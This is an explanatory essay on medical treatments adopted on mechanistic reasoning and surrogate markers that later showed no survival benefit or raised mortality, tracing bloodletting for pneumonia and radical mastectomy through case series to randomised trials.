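# Medical treatments adopted on mechanistic reasoning that later proved to raise mortality

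## How a treatment can improve a measurement and still cause deaths

Some medical treatments were accepted because doctors could explain how they worked, and later turned out to kill more patients than they saved. Typically, doctors have a causal explanation of a disease and find a treatment that interrupts the process at a convenient step. A measurement in their patients changes as the explanation predicts, and the treatment spreads. Years or decades later, somebody counts the deaths and finds that patients die more often with the treatment than without it. The standard example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats often come before an early death, and the drugs removed them, but patients who took the drugs died more often.

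### The explanation and the marker

Mechanistic reasoning means inferring that a treatment will help from how the body, the disease and the treatment work. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as a chain or web linking the treatment to the outcomes patients care about, feeling better or living longer. His worked example is oestrogen after the menopause. The body absorbs the tablet, the hormone binds to receptors on various cells, blood fats fall, vessels widen and blood clots less readily. These changes were expected to mean fewer heart attacks. Such a conclusion can be false even when every link is true, because the chain leaves out the drug's other effects.

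The reasoning can fail because the account of the mechanism is either wrong or incomplete. According to *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, bloodletting rested on a plausible but false account of how the body makes blood. The case for the heart-rhythm drugs was correct but incomplete. Incomplete accounts are probably more dangerous today, since a doctor can check the parts that are there and find them sound. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reserves the term "mechanistic reasoning" for claims backed by evidence of a mechanism, not just a compelling story. That requirement is sensible, but it would not have ruled out the oestrogen prediction, which the same paper discusses as a failure of mechanistic reasoning in this stricter sense.

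Howick gives two reasons for caution about mechanistic reasoning. The body is too complicated for anyone to list every mechanism a swallowed drug will set off, and even a known mechanism may respond unpredictably when a doctor interferes with it. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Howick still sees value in mechanistic reasoning. A large goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) presses on the windpipe, and radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so it should help these patients breathe. A trial later found that it does, though Howick doubts the trial was needed. But the mechanism supported only the expected benefit, and the reassurance that radiotherapy would do no serious harm came from earlier clinical studies.

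A surrogate marker usually makes a causal story convincing in practice. This is a measurement, such as cholesterol or heart rhythm, that doctors use in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the American drug regulator and the national research institutes, contrasts it with "a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". The glossary also grades surrogates by their evidence. A surrogate is validated if clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but lacks those data, and the regulator may still approve a drug for a serious disease based on it, with further trials to follow.

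Markers are useful because they change sooner than death rates do, and in more patients. Between 20 and 78 per cent of trials, depending on the field and the definition, use such a marker, called a surrogate, as their main outcome, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. These trials tend to be small and short, so they provide little evidence about harm. Sometimes the marker is a fair guide to the real outcome. The diabetes drug Jardiance was approved because it lowered blood sugar, and two years later it was shown to reduce deaths from heart disease as well, according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, however, cleared plaque from the brain without helping patients. In the worst case, known as the "surrogate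 paradox", the treatment improves the marker but makes the real outcome worse.

### Counting deaths fairly

Researchers can check for this by measuring total mortality, which counts deaths from every cause. Unlike subtler outcomes, total mortality does not improve when a drug only shifts deaths from one cause to another.

A count of deaths needs a comparison. In an observational study, researchers compare people who had a treatment with people who did not, without deciding who gets it. The comparison can mislead because of confounding, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. Early observational studies found that women who took hormones after menopause died less often than women who did not. As Howick points out, researchers also noticed that the women who did not take hormones were more likely to be victims of homicide. Since hormones don't protect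 against murder, the two groups must have led different lives. Researchers can easily measure and adjust for some of those differences, such as smoking, but not others.

The way an observational study defines exposure to a drug can also make the drug look better than it is. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026), a review of the new diabetes and weight-loss drugs, mentions a study that reported a 91 per cent lower risk of death among women with breast cancer who took one. The researchers' definition of exposure produced "immortal time". A patient has to stay alive long enough to start a drug, and that survival was counted as an effect of the drug.

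A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning the treatment at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the treatment. These chance differences shrink as the groups grow. Mechanistic evidence still has a role, which Ueda describes as setting the prior probability that a drug has some effect. Trials and observational studies then revise that probability.

A medical reversal occurs when a trial overturns a practice already in use. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) applies the term to practices that trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, which includes practices that turn out worse. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas et al., 2015) distinguishes reversal from replacement, in which an old treatment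 worked but a newer one works better. In a reversal, patients were getting no benefit all along and may have been harmed.

### One invented trial

A made-up example introduces the numbers that recur in the cases. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 heart attack survivors to a new drug and 1,000 to a placebo, a dummy tablet. After a year, the deaths are as follows:

| | Placebo (1,000 patients) | Drug (1,000 patients) |
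|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the cause the drug targets | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths from all other causes | 10 | 35 |
| Total deaths | 30 | 45 |

A drug can work as intended and still increase total deaths. For example, if a drug prevents 10 of the 20 deaths expected from the cause it targets but causes 25 deaths in another way, 15 more people die than would have without it. Investigators who counted only deaths from the targeted cause could truthfully report that the drug had halved them.

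The relative risk is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, which here is 4.5 per cent ÷ 3 per cent, or 1.5. The absolute risk difference is the treated group's risk minus the comparison group's, or 1.5 percentage points. The number needed to harm is 1 divided by that difference (1 ÷ 0.015), or about 67, which means that one additional patient dies for about every 67 treated for a year.

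A treatment that raises the risk of death by a modest proportion can kill many patients if they are already very sick. If the risk without treatment were 3 in 10,000, a relative risk of 1.5 would mean about one additional death per 6,700 patients. If it were 30 per cent, as it might be in an intensive care unit, the same relative risk would mean about one per seven.

The difference in deaths could also be due to chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, calculated so that 95 per cent of intervals built this way would contain the true value. For the invented trial, the interval around the relative risk of 1.5 runs from 0.95 to 2.36. It includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, which means a doubling of deaths, so the trial has not shown either that the drug raises mortality or that it is safe. With 4,000 patients in each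 group and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.20 and 1.88, which would be strong evidence of harm.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues include in their list of reversals a trial in Ghana that gave vitamin A or placebo to nearly 23,000 newborns. The death rate was 24.5 per 1,000 with the vitamin and 21.8 per 1,000 with placebo, a relative risk of 1.12 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.33). The trial found no sign that the supplement reduces deaths, but it doesn't prove that the supplement increases them, because the interval includes 1.

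### Three verdicts

People who compile lists of medical disasters can easily miss that distinction, so each case here gets one of three verdicts. "Raised mortality" means good evidence shows that more patients died with the treatment than without it. "No survival benefit and other damage" means the treatment did not lengthen life and harmed patients in some other way. "Harm that depends on the patient or is disputed" covers treatments that help some groups and harm others, and treatments on which competent reviewers still disagree.

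It is not clear that radical mastectomy or hormone therapy raised mortality, though both are often listed with treatments that did. Radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, chest muscle and armpit lymph nodes, disfigured women without extending their lives more than smaller operations did. That is a serious failing, but it is not the same as raising mortality. Howick describes the large randomised trial of 2002 as suggesting that women on hormone therapy were more likely to die of heart disease, stroke, dementia and breast cancer. But a 2015 review quoted by Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that the treatment "does not affect the risk of death from all causes", or the risk of death from heart disease, stroke or cancer taken separately. Writers often confuse causing illness with raising mortality, but a treatment can cause illness without detectably changing total mortality.

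### Why a doctor cannot see the deaths

Doctors need statistics to notice that a treatment is killing patients, even though they see those patients die. They can notice some other effects unaided. When insulin arrived in the 1920s, patients with diabetes who would have wasted away recovered in front of their physicians. Nobody needed a comparison group because the recovery was completely different from the expected course.

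Suppose instead that a drug raises the yearly death rate from 3 per cent to 8 per cent, and that one doctor treats 20 such patients a year. She can expect 0.6 deaths a year without the drug and 1.6 with it. The chance that she sees at most one death in a year is 88 per cent without the drug and 52 per cent with it, so a year with a single death is consistent with either rate. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the number of patients needed to tell an event rate of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 20 at 870, with a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The usual formula gives about 650 for 8 per cent against 3 per cent. At 20 patients a year, the doctor would need more than thirty years to see that many, and she would have to leave half of them untreated.

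A doctor can also attribute each death to the heart disease the patient already had. In the pilot study for the big rhythm-drug trial, 100 patients received placebo for a year. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues report in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression* that 19 per cent of them died, developed heart failure or had a worsening of their rhythm. Had they been taking an active drug, the same events could have been blamed on either the drug or the disease. Examining individual cases more closely does not help much. Ueda cites a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who did not know which patients were taking the drug judged that it had caused five deaths, although three of those five patients were on placebo.

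Even a careful doctor can be misled further if she compares her results with published death rates. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* estimates that, without any harm from the drugs, patients like those who enrolled in the main rhythm-drug trial would have died at a rate of 6.3 to 8.4 per cent a year, much as in other studies of heart attack survivors. A rate of 8 per cent on treatment would therefore look normal. But the trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed. They seem to have been at lower risk, and their death rate on placebo was far lower. A doctor would need a placebo group drawn from the same patients to get the right baseline.

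In the early 1980s, John Hampton and his colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether the drug lorcainide suppressed dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack. It did, but nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. That is a relative risk of nearly 9, though with so few deaths the confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 67. Hampton describes the trial in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an essay for the James Lind Library.

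The investigators were not especially worried. About 10 per cent of all their patients had died, as they had expected, and they do not seem to have been troubled that the death rate was 19 per cent in one group and 2 per cent in the other. The causes of death showed no pattern, and small trials often produced odd results. The investigators had also not specified deaths as an outcome in advance, so good trial practice required them to treat the difference as a hypothesis for others to test. Hampton still says nobody can know whether the drug or chance was responsible, though he now thinks it was probably the drug. Several journals rejected the report, the investigators turned to clot-dissolving treatments, and the figures were not published until 1993, four years after the deaths in the large trial were reported.

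## Hospital records: bloodletting and the counting of deaths

About 150 years before Hampton's trial, the Paris physician Pierre Louis used his own hospital records to compare pneumonia patients first bled early in the illness with those first bled later. More of the early group had died. The prevailing theory of fever implied the opposite, and Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd".

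### Why bleeding seemed reasonable

Physicians had bled feverish patients since antiquity. Followers of Galen, the Greek physician whose writings dominated European medicine for over a thousand years, believed that bleeding removed excess heat and possibly putrid matter (Brabin, 2021, *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*). A doctor to the French kings held that it removed the "bad blood" and left the best. According to the history *Once upon a time, inflammation*, the royal surgeon Ambroise Paré bled one young man 27 times in four days and recorded the case so that young surgeons would not be shy about bleeding patients.

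In the early nineteenth century the Paris doctor François Broussais gave bleeding a new justification. He claimed that all fevers came from inflammation of the organs, whereas his colleagues recognised many kinds of fever and regarded some as diseases in their own right. The treatment was therefore to find the inflamed organ and put leeches on the skin over it, so a patient with pneumonia might have a chest covered in them. France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833 alone, according to Alfredo Morabia's essay on Louis for the James Lind Library.

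Doctors also saw signs that bloodletting was working. They judged how much blood to take by the pulse, the patient's flushing, the look of the blood and the onset of fainting. Hunt's *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* (1855) includes case reports from two doctors who did this. One took 30 ounces from a man of 41 and brought his pulse down from 130 to 90. Two days later the man had all his original symptoms and was also coughing blood. The other doctor bled a five-year-old boy weighing about 29 pounds until the pulse softened and the boy turned pale and faint. The pulse was firm again by evening, so the doctor bled the boy again that evening and the next morning. Both patients recovered, and the man credited the bleeding.

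Louis had already explained why these signs were misleading. A long British review of his work, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* (1836), translates his account of a young man who was bled of 25 ounces within about a day of falling ill. The next morning his pain had eased, his pulse was down to 100, and many of those at the bedside thought the pneumonia was over. When Louis examined the chest, he found that the inflammation had spread, and it kept spreading until the fifth day. The reviewer added that bleeding also relieves breathlessness in patients with diseased heart valves, and suggested that this relief was why doctors in every age had bled patients with chest diseases. Pulse and breathing were surrogate markers that responded to blood loss whether or not the lungs were healing.

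Doctors did not treat a failed bleeding as evidence against the theory either. The same reviewer recalled that British doctors had believed they could stop an inflammation at once by taking enough blood, so if the patient was still ill afterwards, they concluded that they had taken too little.

### Louis's 77 patients

Louis's "numerical method" was to count outcomes and state them as proportions. From his records at the Charité hospital he chose 77 patients who had been in good health until they developed pneumonia, and he determined the day each had fallen ill as exactly as he could. He then grouped them by the day they were first bled.

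| | First bleeding on days 1 to 4 | First bleeding on days 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Average age of those who died | 51 | 43 |
| Average illness among survivors | 17.5 days | 20 days |

The relative risk of death with early bleeding, compared with late bleeding, is 1.76, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 3.41. Louis's table includes only patients who were bled, so his figures cannot show whether they would have done better without bleeding. The figures do count against the idea that bleeding stops an inflammation, because if it did, the patients bled early should have died less often.

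Louis looked for other explanations. Patients who were first bled late might already have been through the worst of the disease, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. The two groups' average ages were close, but the early group contained nearly twice as many patients over fifty, and he thought this must have greatly influenced the deaths.

The comparison of early and late bleeding also has an immortal time problem, like the breast cancer study that Ueda criticised. A patient had to live to the fifth day to enter the late group. This probably had little effect on the death counts, because the patients who died had been ill for 19 days on average, by Brabin's calculation. It had more effect on the recovery times, because a patient first bled on day 8 must still have been ill on day 8, so the late group was bound to show longer illnesses. The evidence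 that early bleeding hastened recovery is therefore weak, though Louis and many later writers accepted it.

Morabia reanalysed the data and found that the early group did worse, with a p-value of 0.07. If the timing of bleeding made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. That falls short of the usual threshold of 5 in 100, but Morabia reasonably concludes that a protective effect is highly unlikely. In *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996), he puts it cautiously: early bleeding seems to have shortened the illness in survivors and may have raised short-term mortality. (Brabin cites a later paper by Morabia as showing that early bleeding more than halved the odds of death. In Louis's data it was the late group whose odds were less than half.)

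Louis concluded only that his results set "narrow limits to the utility" of bleeding, and he went on recommending it for severe inflammation of important organs. In a second series, at the Pitié hospital, only 4 of 29 patients died, and he gave part of the credit to bleedings that were fewer but larger. He was less strict about the evidence for other remedies. Twenty of the 29 patients took tartar emetic, an antimony salt that causes vomiting. The survivors among them were ill for three days longer than those who did not take it, which Louis put down to their being older and sicker. He was convinced that the drug worked, partly because most of them felt better the next day, a kind of evidence he had refused to accept for bleeding.

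The British reviewer saw that there was no comparison with patients who had not been bled. He wrote that nobody would know the value of bleeding until someone was bold enough to treat pneumonia with "repose and water-gruel".

### Patients who kept their blood

The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont had proposed such a test in the seventeenth century, but no record shows that anyone carried it out. Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a military surgeon, said in his Edinburgh thesis of 1816 that he had run one during the Peninsular War. He described 366 sick soldiers who were admitted in rotation to three surgeons, so that each surgeon treated a third of them. Hamilton and one colleague never bled their patients. Hamilton lost four and his colleague lost two. The third surgeon bled his patients, and 35 died. If the thirds were equal, 29 per cent of the third surgeon's patients died, compared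 with about 2 per cent of the others.

Rotation would have made the groups much more alike than Louis's were, though differences between the surgeons could still have mattered. But the trial may never have happened. Hamilton's very detailed diaries do not mention it, and his biographer, Lisa Rosner, calls it "almost certainly a fabrication". Milne and Chalmers (2014), in *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*, defend him because he kept records obsessively and his superiors commended his hospital work. They add that even an invented trial would be remarkable, since it would mean he expected a fair comparison to impress his examiners. This is a good point about the history of trials, but it doesn't make the figures more reliable. A result this extreme, reported in a single paragraph at the end of a thesis, should be given little weight.

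Better-documented figures came once some hospitals had given up bleeding. John Hughes Bennett, an Edinburgh professor, published the best known. At the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary 222 of 648 pneumonia patients died in the years of bleeding, and 3 of 115 died later, when he gave them nourishing food instead. Brabin pooled Bennett's numbers with those of other, mostly European, hospitals between about 1820 and the 1860s. Four of the doctors in his collection reported on both kinds of patient:

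| | Deaths among patients bled | Deaths among patients not bled |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett, Edinburgh | 222 of 648 (34.3%) | 3 of 115 (2.6%) |
| Dietl, Vienna | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| Todd, London | 4 of 25 (16.0%) | 6 of 53 (11.3%) |
| Huss, Stockholm | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%) | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%) |
| All hospitals in the collection | 527 of 2,648 (19.9%) | 447 of 3,486 (12.8%) |

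The pooled relative risk is 1.55, with a confidence interval from 1.38 to 1.74, but the interval accounts only for chance. Most of the patients who were not bled fell ill later, after bloodletting had declined, when diet, other drugs and doctors' definition of pneumonia may also have changed.

The pooled figure also depends heavily on Edinburgh. Without Bennett's two groups of 648 and 115 patients, the death rates are about 15 per cent with bleeding and 13 per cent without. In Stockholm, which had the largest numbers and the same doctor in both periods, the difference was little more than one percentage point. Death rates were higher with bleeding in all four comparisons, so bleeding probably did some harm. But it is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference in Edinburgh and almost no difference in Stockholm.

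### The argument over averages

Many of Louis's contemporaries thought such figures were worthless in principle. In 1835 the surgeon Jean Civiale sent the Paris Academy of Sciences a count of operations for bladder stones. Of 5,715 patients whose surgeons had cut the stone out, 1,141 had died. Of 257 whose surgeons had crushed it inside the bladder, 6 had died. The Academy's committee of Poisson, Dulong, Larrey and Double praised his labour but rejected the method. In *Statistical research on conditions caused by calculi* (1835), they argued that a statistician has to ignore a patient's individuality, while a doctor always treats one man with all his peculiarities. They said a mortality table could not be used to predict when a particular patient would die. They also thought observers should weigh medical facts rather than count them, because the facts were too few and too varied, and the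 season, the crowding of the hospital and the surgeon's skill all affected the result.

Two years later the Academy of Medicine took up the question, and Louis defended counting in person. His main opponent, Benigno Risueño d'Amador of Montpellier, spoke over seven sessions. Tröhler (2020) summarises his case in *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*. D'Amador asked what would happen to the minority if doctors gave everyone the treatment that suited the majority. He argued that medicine needed certainty and that probabilities would turn it into a lottery. He also complained that Louis had assembled his groups haphazardly.

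Louis had already answered the objection about unlike patients in his 1835 book. He wrote that cases "need not have a perfect resemblance in order to be grouped" (translated by Murphy in *Medical Knowledge and Statistical Methods in Early Nineteenth-Century France*, 1981). He argued that the difficulty of finding similar cases affected every other method just as much, and that counting was needed because nobody could assess a single case with mathematical exactness. He imagined an epidemic in which 500 patients, chosen indiscriminately, had one treatment and another 500 had a different one. In groups that large, he reasoned, the errors would be the same on both sides and would cancel out.

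Louis had the stronger argument about individual patients. An average does not show which patients a treatment will help, but a doctor who relies on experience also generalises from earlier patients, without counting them. Louis was too confident that errors would cancel out. They do so reliably only if something like random allocation makes the groups alike, and the group he bled early had too many old people. Civiale's critics had noticed a similar flaw in his comparison of crushing stones with cutting them out. Surgeons could not safely crush every stone, and more than half of the patients in the cutting group were children, who survived surgery better.

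Neither side in these debates could say how many patients were enough. In 1840 Jules Gavarret, a physician who had studied mathematics under Poisson, proposed at least 200 and preferably 300 in each group, with odds of 212 to 1 against a chance result. By that standard, Louis's two groups would have had to differ by about 30 percentage points, but they differed by 19. Few doctors outside Germany took notice of Gavarret's book. The physiologist Claude Bernard wanted medicine to find certain causes through animal experiments, and thought statistics could offer only conjecture. French academicians also gave clinical figures less weight than dissection and experiment. Tröhler quotes the historian George Weisz, who found that doctors often avoided evaluating a therapy and concentrated on whether it "made sense".

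### A slow retreat

How much Louis changed practice is unclear. Broussais's theory had lost support before Louis's book appeared in 1835, and bleeding outlasted the theory. In 1838 a British reviewer thought the dangers described in a German doctor's book, *On the Injurious Consequences of Unnecessary and Immoderate Bloodletting*, were exaggerated. Doctors could also use counts to defend bleeding. One of the Buffalo doctors reported in 1855 that 14 patients he had bled in the first three days recovered in about 8 days on average, against 13 days for 8 patients he had not bled. The unbled patients had milder disease, which he took as further proof that bleeding worked, apparently without considering that he had chosen whom to bleed.

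Southgate wrote in *An Essay Read before the Medical Association of the State of Georgia* that by 1860 many American practitioners had almost abandoned general bleeding, and he asked his colleagues whether this was progress or retreat. Seven years later, in *Bloodletting Then and Now*, the Kentucky doctor Spillman welcomed a colleague's "Plea for the Lancet". William Osler, an influential medical teacher, still recommended moderate bleeding of about half a litre for pneumonia in his 1892 textbook. Later editions kept the advice until 1947, as a way to lower venous pressure when pneumonia led to heart failure.

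That use may have helped some patients. Brabin suggests that a moderate early bleeding could also have slowed an infection by depriving bacteria of iron, whereas heavy bleeding would have left patients anaemic and short of oxygen. This argument is also mechanistic, and nobody has tested bleeding for pneumonia in a randomised trial. Heavy bleeding probably killed some of these patients, but the hospital records are too confounded to show that the practice as a whole raised mortality. The verdict is therefore that the harm depends on the patient or is disputed.

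## Surgeons' case series against randomised trials: radical mastectomy

In 1894 the American surgeon William Halsted published his results for 50 women with breast cancer on whom he had performed the radical mastectomy, a very large operation of his own design, at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Unlike Louis, he had no second group of patients for comparison. Surgeons around the world adopted the operation, and it remained the standard treatment until the 1970s.

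### The theory and the operation

Halsted and the New York surgeon Willy Meyer thought that breast cancer starts in one place and spreads outwards. In their theory, which *The Changing Face of Mastectomy (from Mutilation to Aid to Breast Reconstruction)* describes, a tumour first invades the tissue around it and then travels through the lymph ducts to nearby lymph nodes, which trap the cancer cells for a time. Cells travel through the blood to distant organs only later, so a surgeon would cure a woman by removing the whole region while it still contained all of her cancer.

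Anatomy seemed to support radical mastectomy. Earlier surgeons had usually left the chest muscle in place because they believed cancer did not enter it, but Halsted had seen cases in which it did. Mynter, in *Remarks on Cancer of the Breast* (1895), pointed to a network of lymph vessels on the muscle's surface and concluded that removing the tumour and armpit glands was no longer enough.

In *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast* (1894), Halsted described taking out the breast, the larger chest muscle and the armpit nodes in one piece, because cutting the tissue up might leave cancer behind. An 1899 *Book Review* reported that he had since extended the operation into the neck in every case, and that it took two to four hours and left a wound that needed a skin graft at least as large as a hand. The reviewer was "appalled" by the operation but thought its results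 better than any before.

Some of Halsted's first patients could not raise an arm far enough to do their hair. He relieved this stiffness with skin grafts. He considered such disabilities trivial compared with dying, and added that the women were 55 on average and no longer very active members of society. Later surgeons often combined the operation with radiotherapy, after which many women had a permanently swollen arm.

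### A clean scar

Halsted judged his operation mainly by local recurrence, the return of cancer in the area he had operated on. His theory made this surrogate marker look very good, because if cancer spreads outwards without gaps, a woman whose scar stays clean should be cured. Only three of his 50 patients had a local recurrence, and eight more had one outside the area. Within a year Mynter was quoting "a cure of 94 per cent", though he admitted that the cases were perhaps too recent for reliable statistics. Halsted's first patient had died of cancer in her other breast less than two years after the operation, according to The Scientist.

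The results looked much worse once enough time had passed to count survivors. In 1898 Halsted reported that 31 of the 76 women he had operated on more than three years earlier were alive without a recurrence. *The Results of Operations for Cancer of the Breast* (English, 1908) gives Halsted's later figures. Of 210 women he could trace, 89 were well after three years, but 14 of those later relapsed. He counted the remaining 75, or 36 per cent, as cured. They included 45 of the 60 women with no sign of cancer in the armpit nodes, but only about one in five of the rest.

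English, a London surgeon who strongly supported the operation, had seen only one local recurrence in his own 32 cases. But four of the women had died of tumours in the lungs or elsewhere without any regrowth at the site of the operation, which shows even more clearly that local recurrence was a weak marker. English wrote that such deposits were almost always there before surgery, and that an operation could not usually control them. He still urged surgeons to perform the full operation for even the smallest tumours.

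### What a series of patients cannot show

English believed that women were living longer partly because surgery had improved and partly because family doctors were sending them to surgeons much sooner. Halsted's figures could not separate the two. If a woman will die of her cancer in 1910 whatever anyone does, she survives for three years after an operation in 1907 and five years after one in 1905. The earlier operation appears to have worked better, although she dies at the same time either way.

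Surgeons also reserved radical mastectomy for women whose cancer they thought they could remove. *Results of treatment of breast cancer in South-East England* describes a registry of 16,516 women whose cancers were recorded between 1958 and 1962. The highest five-year survival was 82 per cent, in women under 44 with localised disease who had a radical mastectomy without radiotherapy, compared with 42 per cent for all patients. Because of how surgeons selected patients, much of that gap would exist even if the operation did nothing.

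No one knew how long similar women would live without surgery. Retsky, Demicheli and colleagues (2010) collected some estimates in *Surgery Triggers Outgrowth of Latent Distant Disease in Breast Cancer*. In a Philadelphia series published in 1880, 5 per cent of 97 untreated women lived more than five years. Among 145 untreated women in Ontario between 1938 and 1956, 35 per cent survived five years from their first symptom, and in the small group with localised disease the figure was nearly 70 per cent. A surgeon who operated only on localised tumours could therefore report nearly 70 per cent five-year survival without extending anyone's life.

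Only 23 per cent of Halsted's patients survived ten years, according to Retsky and colleagues. Surgeons concluded, much as bloodletters had when a bleeding failed, that they had not done enough. About a quarter of the breast's lymph drains to nodes inside the chest, which Halsted's operation left behind, so some surgeons began removing those as well. Under the theory, they could blame any death on a missed node, which made the larger operation easy to justify. Jerome Urban, an American surgeon who promoted these "superradical" operations, gave them up in 1963 after finding that ten-year survival was no better.

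### The dissenters

The London surgeon Geoffrey Keynes treated breast cancer with small operations and radium implants, and in the late 1930s he argued that radical mastectomy offered no survival advantage. In 1948 the Edinburgh radiotherapist Robert McWhirter defended that position at a meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine. He favoured radiotherapy after simple mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the chest muscles and armpit nodes. According to *‘No ordinary meeting’*, the publicity around the meeting was so hostile that Keynes abandoned his research. Crile (1971), in *Treatment of cancer of the breast*, recalled that in some American hospitals a surgeon had to justify a simple mastectomy or risk losing his right to operate there.

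In 1955 George Crile, a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, began his own comparison, performing mainly simple mastectomies while his colleagues continued with radical ones. It lasted only three years because his colleagues lost faith in the radical operation. In a later analysis he compared women with tumours of similar size and no sign of cancer in the nodes. Five years after surgery, 85 per cent of the 116 who had simple mastectomies were alive, against 70 per cent of the 60 whose nodes he and his colleagues had removed.

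Crile explained this with the theory that healthy lymph nodes help the body fight cancer, so removing them lets it spread. In his laboratory, mice that lost uninvolved nodes along with their tumours developed distant tumours twice as often. His theory was as plausible as Halsted's, and he tested it with much the same kind of evidence. He conceded that without randomisation he could not rule out selection effects. His definition of healthy nodes probably also made the simple operation look better. Women who had that operation qualified only if their nodes showed no palpable cancer for at least five years, which excluded those whose disease had progressed in the nodes.

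Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, argued instead that breast cancer often spreads through the blood before anyone can detect the lump, so many patients already have a systemic disease, one affecting the whole body, when they first see a doctor. Retsky and colleagues list two predictions of this model: the extent of surgery on the breast should not affect survival, and drugs that reach the whole body should help even when the tumour looks localised. A randomised trial could test the first prediction directly.

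### The trials

Danish researchers had already run a randomised trial. Crile cites this 1959 study by Kaae and Johansen, which found no difference in survival between an operation even more extensive than Halsted's and McWhirter's simple mastectomy with radiotherapy. Many surgeons still resisted. According to Testing Treatments' *Mutilating surgery*, the decisive comparisons came late because doctors on both sides felt so strongly.

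Fisher's B-04 trial enrolled women at 34 American centres between 1971 and 1974. It randomly assigned 1,079 women whose armpit nodes felt normal to radical mastectomy, total (simple) mastectomy with radiotherapy, or total mastectomy alone. Women in the last group had their nodes removed only if cancer appeared there later. Another 586 women, whose nodes felt cancerous, had either radical mastectomy or total mastectomy with radiotherapy. None of the women received drugs to prevent a relapse, so the results are unusually good evidence about surgery itself.

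The table combines hazard ratios from *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) with survival figures from *Locoregional Management of Breast Cancer* and Wiki Journal Club's *NSABP B-04*. A hazard ratio compares death rates over the whole follow-up. Here, a ratio above 1 means more deaths with the smaller operation.

| Nodes at the start | Treatment | Alive at 25 years | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
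|---|---|---|---|
| Felt normal | Radical mastectomy | 25% | comparison group |
| Felt normal | Total mastectomy and radiotherapy | 19% | 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28) |
| Felt normal | Total mastectomy alone | 26% | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) |
| Felt cancerous | Radical mastectomy | 14% | comparison group |
| Felt cancerous | Total mastectomy and radiotherapy | 14% | 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) |

The most damaging result for Halsted's theory concerns cancer hidden in the lymph nodes. When surgeons removed nodes that had felt normal, they found cancer in the nodes of about 40 per cent of the women. Because treatment was assigned at random, about the same proportion of the women who had total mastectomy alone must have kept cancerous nodes. Yet only about 18 per cent of that group later needed an operation on the armpit, and the group did not die significantly faster than the women whose nodes had been removed.

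Local recurrence was also a poor guide to survival. Among women whose nodes had felt normal, it affected 1.1 per cent within ten years after total mastectomy with radiotherapy, 4.4 per cent after radical mastectomy and 7.7 per cent after total mastectomy alone. Survival at 25 years was lowest in the first group and highest in the last, though chance could easily explain the survival differences.

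Fisher and his colleagues acknowledged that B-04 could not exclude differences of a few percentage points in survival between the operations. If 25 per cent of women survive 25 years after radical mastectomy, the interval from 0.87 to 1.23 is compatible with about 18 to 30 per cent surviving after total mastectomy alone, assuming the ratio stays constant. Such a difference would matter to many women, but it is far smaller than the one Halsted's followers had claimed. English had called the results of the radical operation "infinitely better" than those of lesser ones.

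The same interval is consistent with radical mastectomy raising the death rate by up to 15 per cent or lowering it by up to 19 per cent. All three estimates slightly favour the radical operation. They also count against Crile's theory, because if healthy nodes protected patients as much as his figures suggested, women who kept theirs should have done much better.

### Keeping the breast

Every woman in B-04 had a breast removed, so Fisher's next trial, B-06, tested whether that was necessary. From 1976 it compared total mastectomy with lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and a margin of tissue around it, with or without radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002) covers 1,851 women. Cancer returned in the same breast in 39 per cent of those who had lumpectomy alone and 14 per cent of those who also had radiotherapy, but survival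 did not differ significantly among the three groups. Compared with mastectomy, the hazard ratio for death was 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) for lumpectomy alone and 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) for lumpectomy with radiotherapy.

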